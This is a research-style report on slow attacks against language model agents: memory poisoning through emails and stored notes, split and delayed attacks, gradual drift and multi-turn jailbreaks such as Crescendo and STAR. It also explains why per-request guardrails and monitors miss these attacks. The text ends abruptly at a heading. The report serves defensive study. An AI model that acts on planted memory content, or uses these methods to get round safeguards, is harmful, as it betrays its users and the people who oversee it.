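# Slow attacks on language models with long contexts and memory

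## What a language model system carries forward, and what a per-request check sees

A slow attack on a language model system spreads a manipulation over time, so that a check on any single message, document or action is likely to miss it. An attacker may steer a long conversation in small steps, or plant a false note that the system reads again weeks later. These attacks depend on what the system keeps from one request to the next. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) observes in its taxonomy of threats to AI agents that most current safeguards assess one prompt, output or action at a time.

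A language model takes in text and replies with text. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it use tools, which are functions that read email, search the web or send a payment. The model produces a tool's name and parameters, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text.

### What the model receives on each call

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default and the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes text generation requests the same way. So when a user types a tenth message, the application sends it along with the previous nine messages and their replies. The developer can also write the earlier replies by hand, as Anthropic does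 in one of its examples, and the model has no record of its own that would contradict them.

Both companies also offer to store the history for the developer. OpenAI stores a conversation under a lasting identifier that an application can use across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a feature in beta that holds a conversation until five minutes after the last request. Storing the history this way does not give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input each time.

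A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. The *context window* is the space for text in a single request. Providers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI counts the model's input, output and any intermediate reasoning against the limit. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, puts the windows of recent leading models at one to ten million tokens. A *session* is one continuous conversation or task, after which the software clears the context window.

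Long tasks can still exceed the limit, and then the application has to cut something. Google's *Manage application history* suggests keeping fewer of the recent messages or shortening the summary of the older ones. Replacing the older part of a long context with a summary is called *compaction*. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact even when it is working normally.

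None of this outlasts the session unless something saves it. A *persistent memory* is a store that the system writes to in one session and reads from in later ones. *Retrieval* fetches stored memories or documents and places them in the model's context. Lin and colleagues stress that a bigger context window does not replace such a store, because nothing automatically keeps the window's contents for future sessions.

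Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks through memory, set out the cycle in a form that fits many agents:

- Before a session starts, the software searches the memory using the user's new request and puts what it finds in front of that request.
- The agent then works in a fresh context window.
- When the session ends, the software hands a record of it to the memory system. The record holds the request, the model's messages, the tool calls, whatever the tools returned, and the final response.
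- The memory system extracts facts from the record, or merges and links them with older entries.

The record mixes text from different sources. If the agent read a stranger's email during the session, the memory system receives the stranger's text along with the user's own words. It later retrieves the entry without checking where it came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives this as a main reason attackers target long-term memory.

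*Carried state* means anything that outlasts a request and can affect a later one: conversation history, summaries, memories, documents, files. Azarafrooz adds less obvious examples, such as a database row that a tool call altered or a setting that the next agent reads. Often no record links these values to the prompts that produced them.

### What each check receives

A *per-request control* is a filter, classifier or rule that checks one message, document or action without access to earlier ones. An input filter checks the user's message before the model runs, an output filter checks the reply before the user gets it, and a tool-call check examines an action before the software carries it out. Many systems also check what a tool returns, because tool results are the usual route for *indirect prompt injection*, in which instructions are hidden in content that the model reads while working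 for someone else.

What matters for slow attacks is the exact text that goes into each of these, and documentation is often vague about it. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* is more useful than most because it prints the code. The input check finds the most recent user message, sends each block of text in it to the classifier, and stops there. The tool-call check sends each text parameter on its own, so that for an email tool the recipient's address and the body of the message would go to the classifier separately. The check on results sends the text of that one result. None of these calls includes the earlier turns as such, or the entries in the memory store. (AWS intends the three checks as additions to its existing guardrail on the model's prompts and responses.)

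Other designs pass more to the check. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide to its software kit for agents, the input check receives the same input as the agent, including the history if the application supplies it there. The output check receives the final output, and the tool check receives the arguments of the call or its result. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in a chain of several agents, the input check runs only for the first agent and the output check only for the one that produces the final answer, while tool checks cover only the tools to which the developer attached them. The developer can also make the run pause until a person approves a sensitive action.

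Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* describes a similar arrangement, with separate automated judges for user input, tool results, tool calls and replies. The judge for tool results checks new results. If an email passes this check in March, a memory derived from it does not count as a new tool result in May unless the agent fetches memories through a tool.

Some guardrails read more than the latest message, so Azarafrooz's general statement that guardrails judge each message in isolation is too strong. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that several deployed moderation systems, including Meta's moderation model Llama Guard, now read the conversation and not just the latest turn. Lakera's *screening roles*, the documentation of a commercial filter, requires developers to include the conversation history in tool-call checks so that the filter can compare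 the call with what the user asked for. These checks have a better chance against an attack that unfolds within one conversation. But a conversation history normally goes back only to the start of the session, so a filter that reads all of May's conversation still doesn't have the email from March.

A per-request check run on every turn of a record can still find only harm that shows within a single turn. *AgentDoG* (2026) used guard models this way when it compared them on full records of agents' work. It split each record into turns, gave the models one turn at a time, and labelled the whole record unsafe if any exchange between user and agent was judged unsafe. It did so because one of the models, ShieldGemma, has a context window of only 8,192 tokens and failed on complete records.

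### The invoice example

Yang and colleagues open with an example in which an email misstates a user's preference, claiming that outgoing invoices should also go to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to every invoice from then on. The steps below add the four kinds of check to this example, with inputs roughly as in the AWS code. The results are inferred from what each check receives, not measured.

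**The agent reads the email.** The user asks the agent to go through the morning's mail. The input filter receives this harmless request, and the tool-call check receives the name of a mailbox and perhaps a date. The check on tool results then receives the emails themselves. It has the best chance of any control to catch the false claim, because it receives the claim in full. But the claim looks like a routine record. It contains no password or abuse, and whether it is true depends on what the user wants, which the check cannot know. A filter might catch a clumsy version that looks like a command to the agent, but a plausible false fact is harder to catch. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, reports that the content detectors it tried look for signs of injection and leaked secrets, and do poorly on this sort of entry. Finally, the output filter receives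 the agent's summary of the mail and finds nothing wrong with it.

**The memory system stores the claim.** When the session ends, the software writes its record to memory, where the claim becomes a note that the user wants copies of invoices sent to that address. If the memory software does this by itself, none of the four checks runs, because there is no new user message, tool call by the model or reply. Some agents save memories through a tool instead. The tool-call check would then receive one sentence stating a preference, which is what such a memory is for. The note no longer includes the sender of the email. For Lin and colleagues, the central security question about writing to memory is whether outside content can enter as if the user had endorsed it.

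Weeks later, the user asks the system to send an invoice to a client. The input filter receives an ordinary request and passes it. The software then retrieves the stored preference and adds it before the request. A filter that runs after this step also receives the preference, but the preference fits the request well, and the email that would explain it is no longer in the context.

The agent sends the invoice to the client, with a copy to the attacker. The tool-call check receives the two addresses and the covering note as separate pieces of text, and passes them because each is unremarkable on its own. The output filter receives a sentence confirming that the invoice has gone out, and passes that too.

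A check that compares the action with the user's goal, like the one documented in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, might do better at this last step. It blocks calls unrelated to the request, such as a wire transfer during a question about the weather, and allows related actions that help accomplish the goal. Here the goal is to send an invoice, and only the extra recipient is odd. If the check sees only the user's request, it may well flag that recipient. If it also sees the retrieved preference and treats it as the user's own, copying them in looks like something the user asked for. The published scores are very high, but they come from 1,000 synthetic conversations, and the example given of a bad call is an agent looking up the user's bank accounts while scheduling a meeting. They are therefore weak evidence of how the check would handle an action this close to the user's request.

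Simpler measures could also work. AWS mentions allowlists among the fast, fixed checks a developer can add, and a list of approved recipients would stop the copy even if the check had no access to the email. A person who has to approve the message might notice the second address.

*MemSecBench* (2026), another benchmark for memory attacks, names the two errors that make the example possible. A provenance or authority failure is treating an untrusted memory as authoritative. An action binding failure is tying remembered content to a recipient without enough validation, and it happens only when the agent acts, however long the memory has been stored. The text of a memory may reveal little about whether it is harmful. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), a normal-looking entry redirects a payment, while textual features make a different, harmless entry look suspicious.

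### Gradual drift, split attacks and delayed attacks

The invoice case is a *delayed attack*, in which the attacker plants something in one session that takes effect in a later one. *Bad Memory* (2026) compares this to cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets malicious code into a web page. Ordinary indirect prompt injection resembles the kind of cross-site scripting that works only while the site is answering the victim's request, while injection into memory resembles the kind where the site stores the code and serves it again on later visits.

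In a *split attack*, harmless-looking parts do harm only when the system combines them. *MemPoison* (2026) gives an example with three memories. The first records that a company has two environments for its software, the second records that the newer one is faster, and the third gives the address of the newer one, which belongs to the attacker.

In *gradual drift*, each step shifts the carried state a little and no single step is alarming. For example, a supplier's messages over two months might move an agent's notes about that supplier from "new" to "reliable" to "no second approval needed". More generally, Lin and colleagues write that an agent with many slightly biased memories may change its behaviour long before any one of them triggers a safety classifier.

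An attack can have more than one of these shapes. For example, a split attack whose parts arrive weeks apart is also delayed. The distinction is still useful because the shapes defeat a filter for different reasons. The filter that checked the invoice email received the complete claim but failed to identify it as false. A filter with better information about who may set the user's preferences could have succeeded. In a split attack, there may be no single record that contains the harm, and in gradual drift, each note may even be a fair reading of the one before.

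The names used in the literature do not match these distinctions. Azarafrooz uses "slow-drip" for an attack that scatters the fragments of one forbidden instruction over more than fifty sessions, which this report calls a split attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by timescale and calls one class "cross-session cumulative". To put a paper in that class, however, Chu requires only a write to memory that persists across sessions. A single poisoned document that alters behaviour weeks later therefore qualifies, although nothing has accumulated. *DriftGuard* uses the term "memory drift", but the attacks it aims to detect include single memories that lie dormant until a sensitive topic comes up.

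Many studies of *memory poisoning*, the planting of malicious content in an agent's persistent memory, test the delayed effect of one write, not slow accumulation. Yang and colleagues, for example, run up to 60 sessions in a row, but the attacker adds text to one tool result, once, and only ordinary tasks follow. This design can measure how long a planted memory survives and how often the agent acts on it. The agent may even copy the planted content into new memories by itself, so that one write grows. But the design cannot measure how many small pushes an attacker would need to change an agent's behaviour, or whether merging memories would cancel those pushes or add them up. Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning within one run to future work.

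## Theory: why checking requests one at a time can miss an attack

A better classifier might have caught the false claim in the invoice email, but no classifier can detect harm that is not in the text it receives. We can distinguish these two cases with some notation.

Let s(t) be the carried state at step t, and let x(t) be whatever comes in at that step, such as a user's message, an email or a tool result. The system combines them into the next state:

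s(t+1) = U(s(t), x(t))

U stands for everything that updates the state, including the model, the summariser and the memory software. In the invoice example, x(t) is the email, and U produces a state that contains the false preference. A per-request control computes only f(x(t)), which is either "pass" or "block". But harm depends on the whole sequence x(1), …, x(T), because that sequence determines the state in which the system finally acts.

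### Why a per-request filter cannot be both permissive and complete

A request is ordinary if it also occurs in some harmless session that the system should serve. A filter is permissive if it passes every ordinary request, and complete if it blocks at least one step of every harmful sequence.

Suppose some harmful sequence consists entirely of ordinary requests. A permissive filter passes each one, so the whole attack goes through and the filter is not complete. To stop the attack, a filter would have to block at least one of these requests. Because its decision depends only on the request, it would also block the same request from honest users.

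The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it still holds for a larger model or one trained on more data. Tolerating some errors does not help much either. If a filter blocks 1% of ordinary requests at random, an attack made of 20 such requests gets through untouched about 82% of the time. If the filter blocks 10% of them, the attack gets through only about 12% of the time, but a harmless conversation of 20 turns then has the same chance of finishing without interruption.

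The most debatable part of the proof is its assumption that every part of the attack has an innocent use as far as the filter can tell. In the *MemPoison* example, only the attacker's address is wrong, and a filter with a list of known malicious addresses could block that memory without reading the other two. Without such a list, the filter can't distinguish the address from any other. The proof therefore doesn't cover attacks with even one step that has no innocent use, which a per-request control could still stop.

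A filter that also receives the state computes f(s(t), x(t)). The proof does not apply to such a filter, because the filter can pass a request in one state and block the same request in another.

### A cumulative-sum detector, with invented numbers

Suppose a scorer rates how far each turn moves a conversation toward some harmful result, and an alarm goes off when a single turn scores 0.30 or more. An attacker takes 20 turns that each score 0.04, for a total of 0.80. The alarm doesn't go off, and it wouldn't however many such turns the attacker took, because it checks each turn separately.

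A cumulative-sum detector is a standard tool for finding small, persistent shifts. It keeps a running total C. At each turn it adds the turn's score r(t), subtracts a fixed allowance, and never lets the total fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.02:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + r(t) − 0.02)

The attack now raises C by 0.02 a turn. C reaches 0.30 after turn 15 and passes it at turn 16, triggering the alarm. By then the attacker has added a total of 0.64. The alarm comes four turns before the damage if damage begins at 0.80, but too late if it begins at 0.50.

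| Added per turn | Per-turn alarm | C passes 0.30 | Total risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | silent | turn 6 | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | silent | turn 16 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | silent | never | no limit |

The allowance exists because honest users' turns also score a little above zero. If every honest turn scored 0.01 and there were no allowance, every long conversation would set off the alarm at turn 31. An allowance of 0.02 prevents this, but an attacker who adds 0.02 or less per turn also keeps C at zero and still reaches 0.80, in 40 turns or more.

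The detector guarantees that the total rises by at most 0.30 + 0.02n over n turns without an alarm. This limit on the attack's speed is useful if something else cuts the attack short, such as memories that expire or a person who reviews them every month. Otherwise, the detector only delays the attack.

Even the speed limit holds only if C lasts as long as the state it protects. If the software resets C after each session but keeps the memory, the same 20 turns spread evenly over four sessions never bring C above 0.10, while the stored risk still climbs to 0.80. The scorer must also give each step some weight, because every part of a split attack may otherwise score zero and leave C at zero.

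### Boiling-frog poisoning

Some detectors learn what is normal from recent data. An attacker who can influence that data can shift the detector's standard along with the behaviour it monitors. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied this in computer networks in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), long before language model agents existed.

Their detector monitors traffic on the links of a large backbone network. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few main directions in which data varies, to learn how traffic normally rises and falls. It then splits each new measurement into a part that fits this pattern and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged.

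To flood a victim with traffic later without setting off the alarm, the attacker first sends extra traffic along the same route, which makes large swings there look normal. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker starts with very little extra traffic and adds more each week. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) explains that removing the flagged data does not stop this, because each week's detector misses some of the extra traffic and the next detector trains on what was missed. The malicious data therefore builds up.

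In the notation above, s(t) is the detector's model of normal traffic, x(t) is a week of traffic, and U is the retraining. The detector compares new data with a state built from old data, so it is not a per-request control. It still fails, because the attacker is moving that state. A check that relies on the invoice agent's stored preferences has the same weakness.

On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of attacks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports a 50% chance of evasion after the volume rose by 5% a week for three weeks. Huang and colleagues compare weekly growth factors from 1.01 to 1.15. Faster growth raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks to raise it as much but was harder to notice.

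In their 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues tested the multi-week attack on simulated traffic because their real traffic, six months of it from the Abilene research network, changed too much from week to week for the detector to work consistently. They argue that steady traffic is the easy case for such a detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. That is a fair point about the mechanism, but it gives no reason to expect a similar evasion rate in other systems, least of all in an agent's memory.

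They also built a defence. The original method finds the directions with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can change a lot. Their version instead uses the median distance from the median, which extreme values barely change, and a threshold less sensitive to outliers. Poisoning had little effect on the resulting model. An agent's memory could use the same principle by limiting how far any one source can shift its state. But a median needs many observations, most of them untampered, and an agent may have only one email about where the invoices should go.

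### Harmful results from permitted parts

In the network case, the attacker pushes repeatedly in one direction. Split attacks rely on combination instead, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the basic argument. They write a forbidden text w as a structure S filled with permitted parts:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A user requests each part of a harmful output in a separate context and combines the parts afterwards. One example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, built from functions that are each harmless. The filter can ensure that each output is permitted, but it has no access to the other parts or to how they fit together.

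Even if a filter allows only two different outputs, each answer can convey one bit, so enough answers can convey any text. This requires a model that follows encoding instructions perfectly and a filter that mostly ignores them. The paper concedes that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would have struggled with the encoding. The result is best read as a limit on what output filters can guarantee.

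The ordinary form of the attack is also limited, because the attacker must know the structure and which parts to ask for. For example, a model that outputs single letters reveals nothing, because a user who could arrange them into the forbidden text would already know it. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say the practical risk needs case-by-case assessment.

How well a filter can work also depends on where the parts of an attack are combined. Azarafrooz notes that when a user extracts information piece by piece, it accumulates with the attacker. No single context in the system contains the whole, so a defender would have to link requests across sessions, and perhaps across accounts. In a split attack through memory, the agent has to combine the parts. If it retrieves them all into one context before it acts, a check at that moment could in principle receive everything. The theory therefore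 implies stricter limits on filters against extraction than on filters against this kind of memory attack.

#### Leakage over many answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether an output is permitted with a quantity. They measure how much an attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises:

leakage = p(after) × log( p(after) / p(before) )

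An attacker whose confidence rises from 25% to 50% gains about 0.35 in natural-log units, and one whose confidence rises from 25% to 90% gains about 1.15. Because the log ratio is multiplied by the final confidence, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts for less than a rise from 10% to 90%, although both are ninefold increases.

Suppose a safeguard ensures that no single answer leaks more than ε on average, whatever the attacker asks. The paper proves that k answers, requested in independent contexts, then leak at most

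kε + a term for the dependence between answers

If ε is 0.05 per answer and the answers are independent, 20 answers could leak up to 1.0. Answers that repeat one another will leak less, but a guarantee that looks strict for one answer may give little protection over 20.

The dependence term matters just as much. If a secret is either 0 or 1, one answer could give the result of a coin flip and another could show whether the secret matches the coin. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the secret, so ε is zero. Together they reveal it completely, so all of the leakage is in the dependence term. This is a pure split attack, while a series of small independent leaks is closer to gradual drift.

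Tighter limits make the model less useful to honest users, which is the conflict between permissive and complete filters again. One safeguard in the paper returns the model's answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. If the worst question would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, it can return one answer in ten. To keep 20 independent answers within a total of 0.05, it could return only one in 200. Wherever the safeguard applies, the model's usefulness falls in the same proportion. For safeguards in general, the paper proves a looser bound, which depends on how much the knowledge an honest user wants overlaps with the forbidden knowledge.

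Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. A small attacking model put harmless-looking subquestions to a larger model, while a safety classifier checked inputs and outputs. They compared this with a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get past the safeguards. With one attacking model, leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for the subquestions and 0.43 for the rewritten prompts. Of about six exchanges per attack, the classifier flagged an average of 0.34 for the subquestions and 1.15 for the rewritten prompts. With the same attacking model, the difference in leakage on the chemistry questions was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that individually permitted answers can together leak hazardous information, but it measures confidence in a multiple-choice answer,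 which is far from the ability to carry out anything dangerous.

### The data-processing argument

If the whole sequence matters, a defender has to decide which record of it to read. Azarafrooz argues for incoming prompts over logs of what happened afterwards. The argument appears in the paper that introduces CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for attacks spread over many sessions, and it treats an attack as a chain:

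attacker's goal → prompt → execution → log

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, applies to chains in which each link depends only on the one before it. In such a chain, no later link can have more mutual information with the start than an earlier link does. The chain here runs from the attacker's goal to the prompt, the execution and then the log, so the prompt contains at least as much information about the goal as the execution does, and the execution at least as much as the log. Azarafrooz concludes that no analysis of the logs, however clever, can recover information lost in the earlier steps.

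The theorem is sound, but it limits only the best detector that anyone could build from each record, and a real detector may fall far short of that limit. In Azarafrooz's own tests, a detector that read a small selection of fragments did better than one that read every prompt. By the same theorem, the selection can't contain more information about the attacker's goal than the full set of prompts it came from. Azarafrooz attributes the result to language models using very long inputs poorly. If so, the detector that read every prompt was limited by how well the model used the information, and a theorem about how much information is available is little help in predicting which design will work.

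The chain also breaks when the attack arrives through retrieved content. In the invoice example, the user asks the agent to go through the morning's mail, and would have asked the same thing if the attacker did not exist. The prompt therefore contains no information about the attacker's goal. The email arrives during execution, so a full log includes it and gives a detector more information than the prompt does.

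One could repair the chain by counting all incoming text as part of the prompt, including emails, documents and retrieved memories, and the inequality would hold again. But the agent fetches much of this text while it works, and what it fetches depends on what it has already done. A detector therefore could not read everything before execution began, and the argument's main practical appeal was that it could.

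A defender may also care more about whether harm occurred than about the attacker's goal. A prompt may show that someone wanted a payment sent, but only the log shows whether the agent sent it. The inequality does not establish which of these two records is more informative about whether harm occurred.

The theorem applies more firmly to memory. The stored note about invoices cannot contain more information about the email's origin than the email did, and it contains much less if the note omits the sender. No classifier can then recover the sender from the note alone, so a check at retrieval needs either the origin stored with the note or access to the original email.

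### How often such attacks work

None of these results gives a success rate. The proof about permissive filters shows that certain attacks would pass if they exist, but not how hard they are to construct or whether the system would respond to them as the attacker hopes.

How much a series of small pushes adds up to depends on U, which the proof leaves open. In the invented example, the state added up the scores, so 20 turns of 0.04 made 0.80. If the state instead lost a tenth of its value at each turn before the new score was added, the same 20 turns would bring it to about 0.35, and it could never exceed 0.40 however long the attacker continued. A summary that drops old details might behave like this. A summary that turns a tentative claim into a firm one would make each push count for more. For a real agent, U consists of a language model, a summariser and a search over stored text, and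 nobody has a formula for it.

An attacker who plants a note also has to guess whether the software will store it, which later request will retrieve it, and what the model will then do. Even in the much simpler network case, the 50% evasion rate came from running the attack and counting the misses.

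## Experiments within one conversation: many turns and long contexts

Within one session, the carried state is mostly the conversation so far. Researchers can study how it affects the model's next reply more easily than they can study memory, because they can rerun a conversation with one part changed. Most of them study *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is then the user rather than a stranger whose email the agent reads.

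### How earlier text affects the next reply

Language models can learn a task from examples in the context without any change to their weights, which is known as in-context learning. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used this to get around safety training by placing hundreds of examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes tests with up to 256 invented dialogues before the real request. A handful of dialogues usually still led to a refusal, but beyond a certain number, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers more and more often.

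The effect followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of example dialogues changed it by about the same factor. Performance on harmless tasks improved along similar curves, so the attack probably relies on the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples. Training the model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of dialogues an attacker needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Many-shot jailbreaking needs a long context but isn't a slow attack, since the whole attack arrives in a single request, which makes this defense possible.

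Crescendo is a jailbreak carried out over several turns. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) began with a harmless question on a related topic, then referred back to the model's answers and asked for a little more each time. They tried ten tasks by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, though Gemini's output filter reacted to the result in two of those 69. They allowed up to four attempts per task, and in most attempts they edited and resubmitted questions the model had refused. Their automated version outperformed earlier jailbreak methods by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

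Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door tactic in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. On this account, the model's earlier replies work as commitments, and its later replies stay consistent with them. They suspect that models give particular weight to their own earlier text.

A later experiment casts doubt on that last part. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) put the whole conversation into one user message, so nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. Their measurements barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. The content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than who wrote them. This evidence comes from five conversations and two versions of one small model,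 Llama-3-8B.

The same experiment supports a different explanation, that earlier turns affect how the model interprets the next request. A request for details may look like history homework after three questions about history. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless exchanges using the model's internal activity. They then gave the model the same harmful final answer with more or fewer of the preceding turns. With more turns in the context, the classifier labelled less of the answer as harmful, and adding one earlier turn usually made the biggest difference. However, they had trained the classifier only on single-turn exchanges, so some of the change may be an error it makes on longer inputs.

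### Success rates on newer models

The near-total success of attacks in 2024 does not extend to every current model. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran two automated attacks using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. X-Teaming uses several models to plan the conversation and revise it along the way, while ActorBreaker plans its questions in advance. Each conversation had up to five turns.

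| Target model | X-Teaming success | ActorBreaker success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

Most of the 2026 models resist attacks far better than the older ones, but X-Teaming still succeeded on nearly half of the requests against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Longer conversations also still help the attack. When the researchers gave X-Teaming five more turns in the conversations where it had failed, its total success rate on GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0%.

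These success rates depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rescored five multi-turn attacks, counting a success only if three automated judges agreed. One attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. With this stricter scoring and a limited number of exchanges, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests with GPT-4o and 18.3% with GPT-5. X-Teaming had the highest success rate on GPT-5, at 25.2%.

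### STAR and the effect of the history

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) that whether a model refuses depends on the state the conversation has put it in. Their test framework, STAR, opens with a softened version of a harmful request and a professional role that makes the request seem legitimate. A second model then writes follow-up questions for up to seven turns and retries when the target becomes more guarded.

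The researchers tested STAR on five models, all now old, using 50 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged that STAR obtained a fully harmful answer for 74.0% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85.5% with Llama-3-70B, 89.0% with Llama-3-8B, 94.5% with GPT-4o and 96.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. STAR replaces refusals in the conversation history with harmless stand-in replies, so these rates apply to an attacker who edits the history, which ordinary chat users don't do.

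Tests that keep the final request fixed and change what comes before it are more informative than the success rates. Shuffling the earlier turns, cutting some of them, and inserting a refusal each reduced compliance, and the refusal had a larger effect late in the conversation. This is good evidence that the history itself influences the reply, but weaker evidence that the influence builds up steadily, because the model complied less when its context contained the last two turns than when it contained only the last one.

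Measurements inside Llama-3-8B also look more like a sudden change than a gradual one. Li and colleagues tracked a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Its strength was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first STAR turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the fall came in the first turn, when STAR had already reworded the request and added the role. Li and colleagues conclude that a safety failure does not require gradual erosion. An attack can therefore take several turns without being gradual drift in the sense used here.

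### Extra turns or extra attempts?

An attacker who takes five turns also gets five chances to succeed. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks is the same as that of repeating single-turn attempts. If so, defenders should worry less about what has accumulated in the conversation and more about how many tries a user gets.

*AutoAdv* (2025), an automated jailbreaking system, succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time with a single turn. The paper attributes the difference to gradual steering and worn-down defences, but extra attempts could also explain much of it. If the 35% comes from one attempt per request, five independent attempts at that rate would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, of the time, without any accumulated history. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder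 to get past a model than others, so repeated single attempts would probably do worse than 88%, though the comparison doesn't show by how much.

A fairer design gives both kinds of attack the same number of calls to the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes close. Each multi-turn method gets one conversation per request, with at most five turns, and the single-turn methods get roughly as many calls. One of them, PAIR, can revise its prompt and try again up to five times, but each new try is sent to the target model without the earlier ones. The number of calls alone therefore can't explain a difference in success.

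*MultiBreak* (2026) controls for fewer factors. It compares single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful goals, allows one attempt at each, and finds that the multi-turn versions expose more failures. But an attempt is a whole conversation, so a six-turn dialogue gets six messages while a single-turn prompt gets one. The paper also groups the dialogues by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked on some model and so would have an advantage over the single-turn prompts.

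Zhang and colleagues first allowed each multi-turn attack up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then at most ten, with no restarts after a failure. On GPT-5, the success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% for X-Teaming and from 81.1% to 45.9% for Chain of Attack, but stayed at about 24% for Crescendo. At these budgets, the amount of search therefore explains a good part of some attacks' success but almost none of Crescendo's. The experiment did not include single-turn attacks, so it does not show whether a ten-turn Crescendo conversation succeeds more often than ten separate single-turn attempts.

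The STAR paper includes a more direct test, which removed the conversation history so that Llama-3-8B received each query on its own. STAR's success rate on a second test set fell from 94% to roughly 70%. Li and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the failures cannot be attributed to isolated prompts. The drop does show that history helps, but the roughly 70% success rate without it also strongly supports the objection, at least on this model.

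Wei and colleagues took successful attacks, removed the earliest messages, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the original attack. For 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average was 51%. For two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in more than half of cases. These figures may be a little low, because each shortened version is another chance for the attack to succeed by luck.

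Wei and colleagues point out that the removed turns may still have been needed to find the later ones. An attacker can learn from an early turn what to ask next, and that turn can also change how the model interprets the next request. The repeated-attempts objection concerns the first effect, which the replays suggest accounts for much of what early turns contribute. The replays also suggest that many attacks need some history, because the last message alone was often not enough.

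#### When only the attacker remembers

In *Transient Turn Injection*, Rayhan and Jahan (2026) tested an attack in which the target model sees none of the earlier conversation. They sent each message in a new session, and an attacking model used the target's latest reply to write the next message. They ran 50 prompts against each of 13 models, with one opening message and nine follow-ups. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 40% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and was 8% for each of the three OpenAI models.

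With so few prompts, 2% is a single unsafe response, and the small differences between models mean little. The preprint is rough, and the units in its comparison with PAIR are unclear, so the comparison does not show how much the method adds to ordinary repeated attempts. The design is still instructive because, as in the piecemeal extraction that Glukhov and colleagues studied, only the attacker sees the whole attack, and even a filter that reads the full conversation receives only one turn.

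### Long contexts without an attacker

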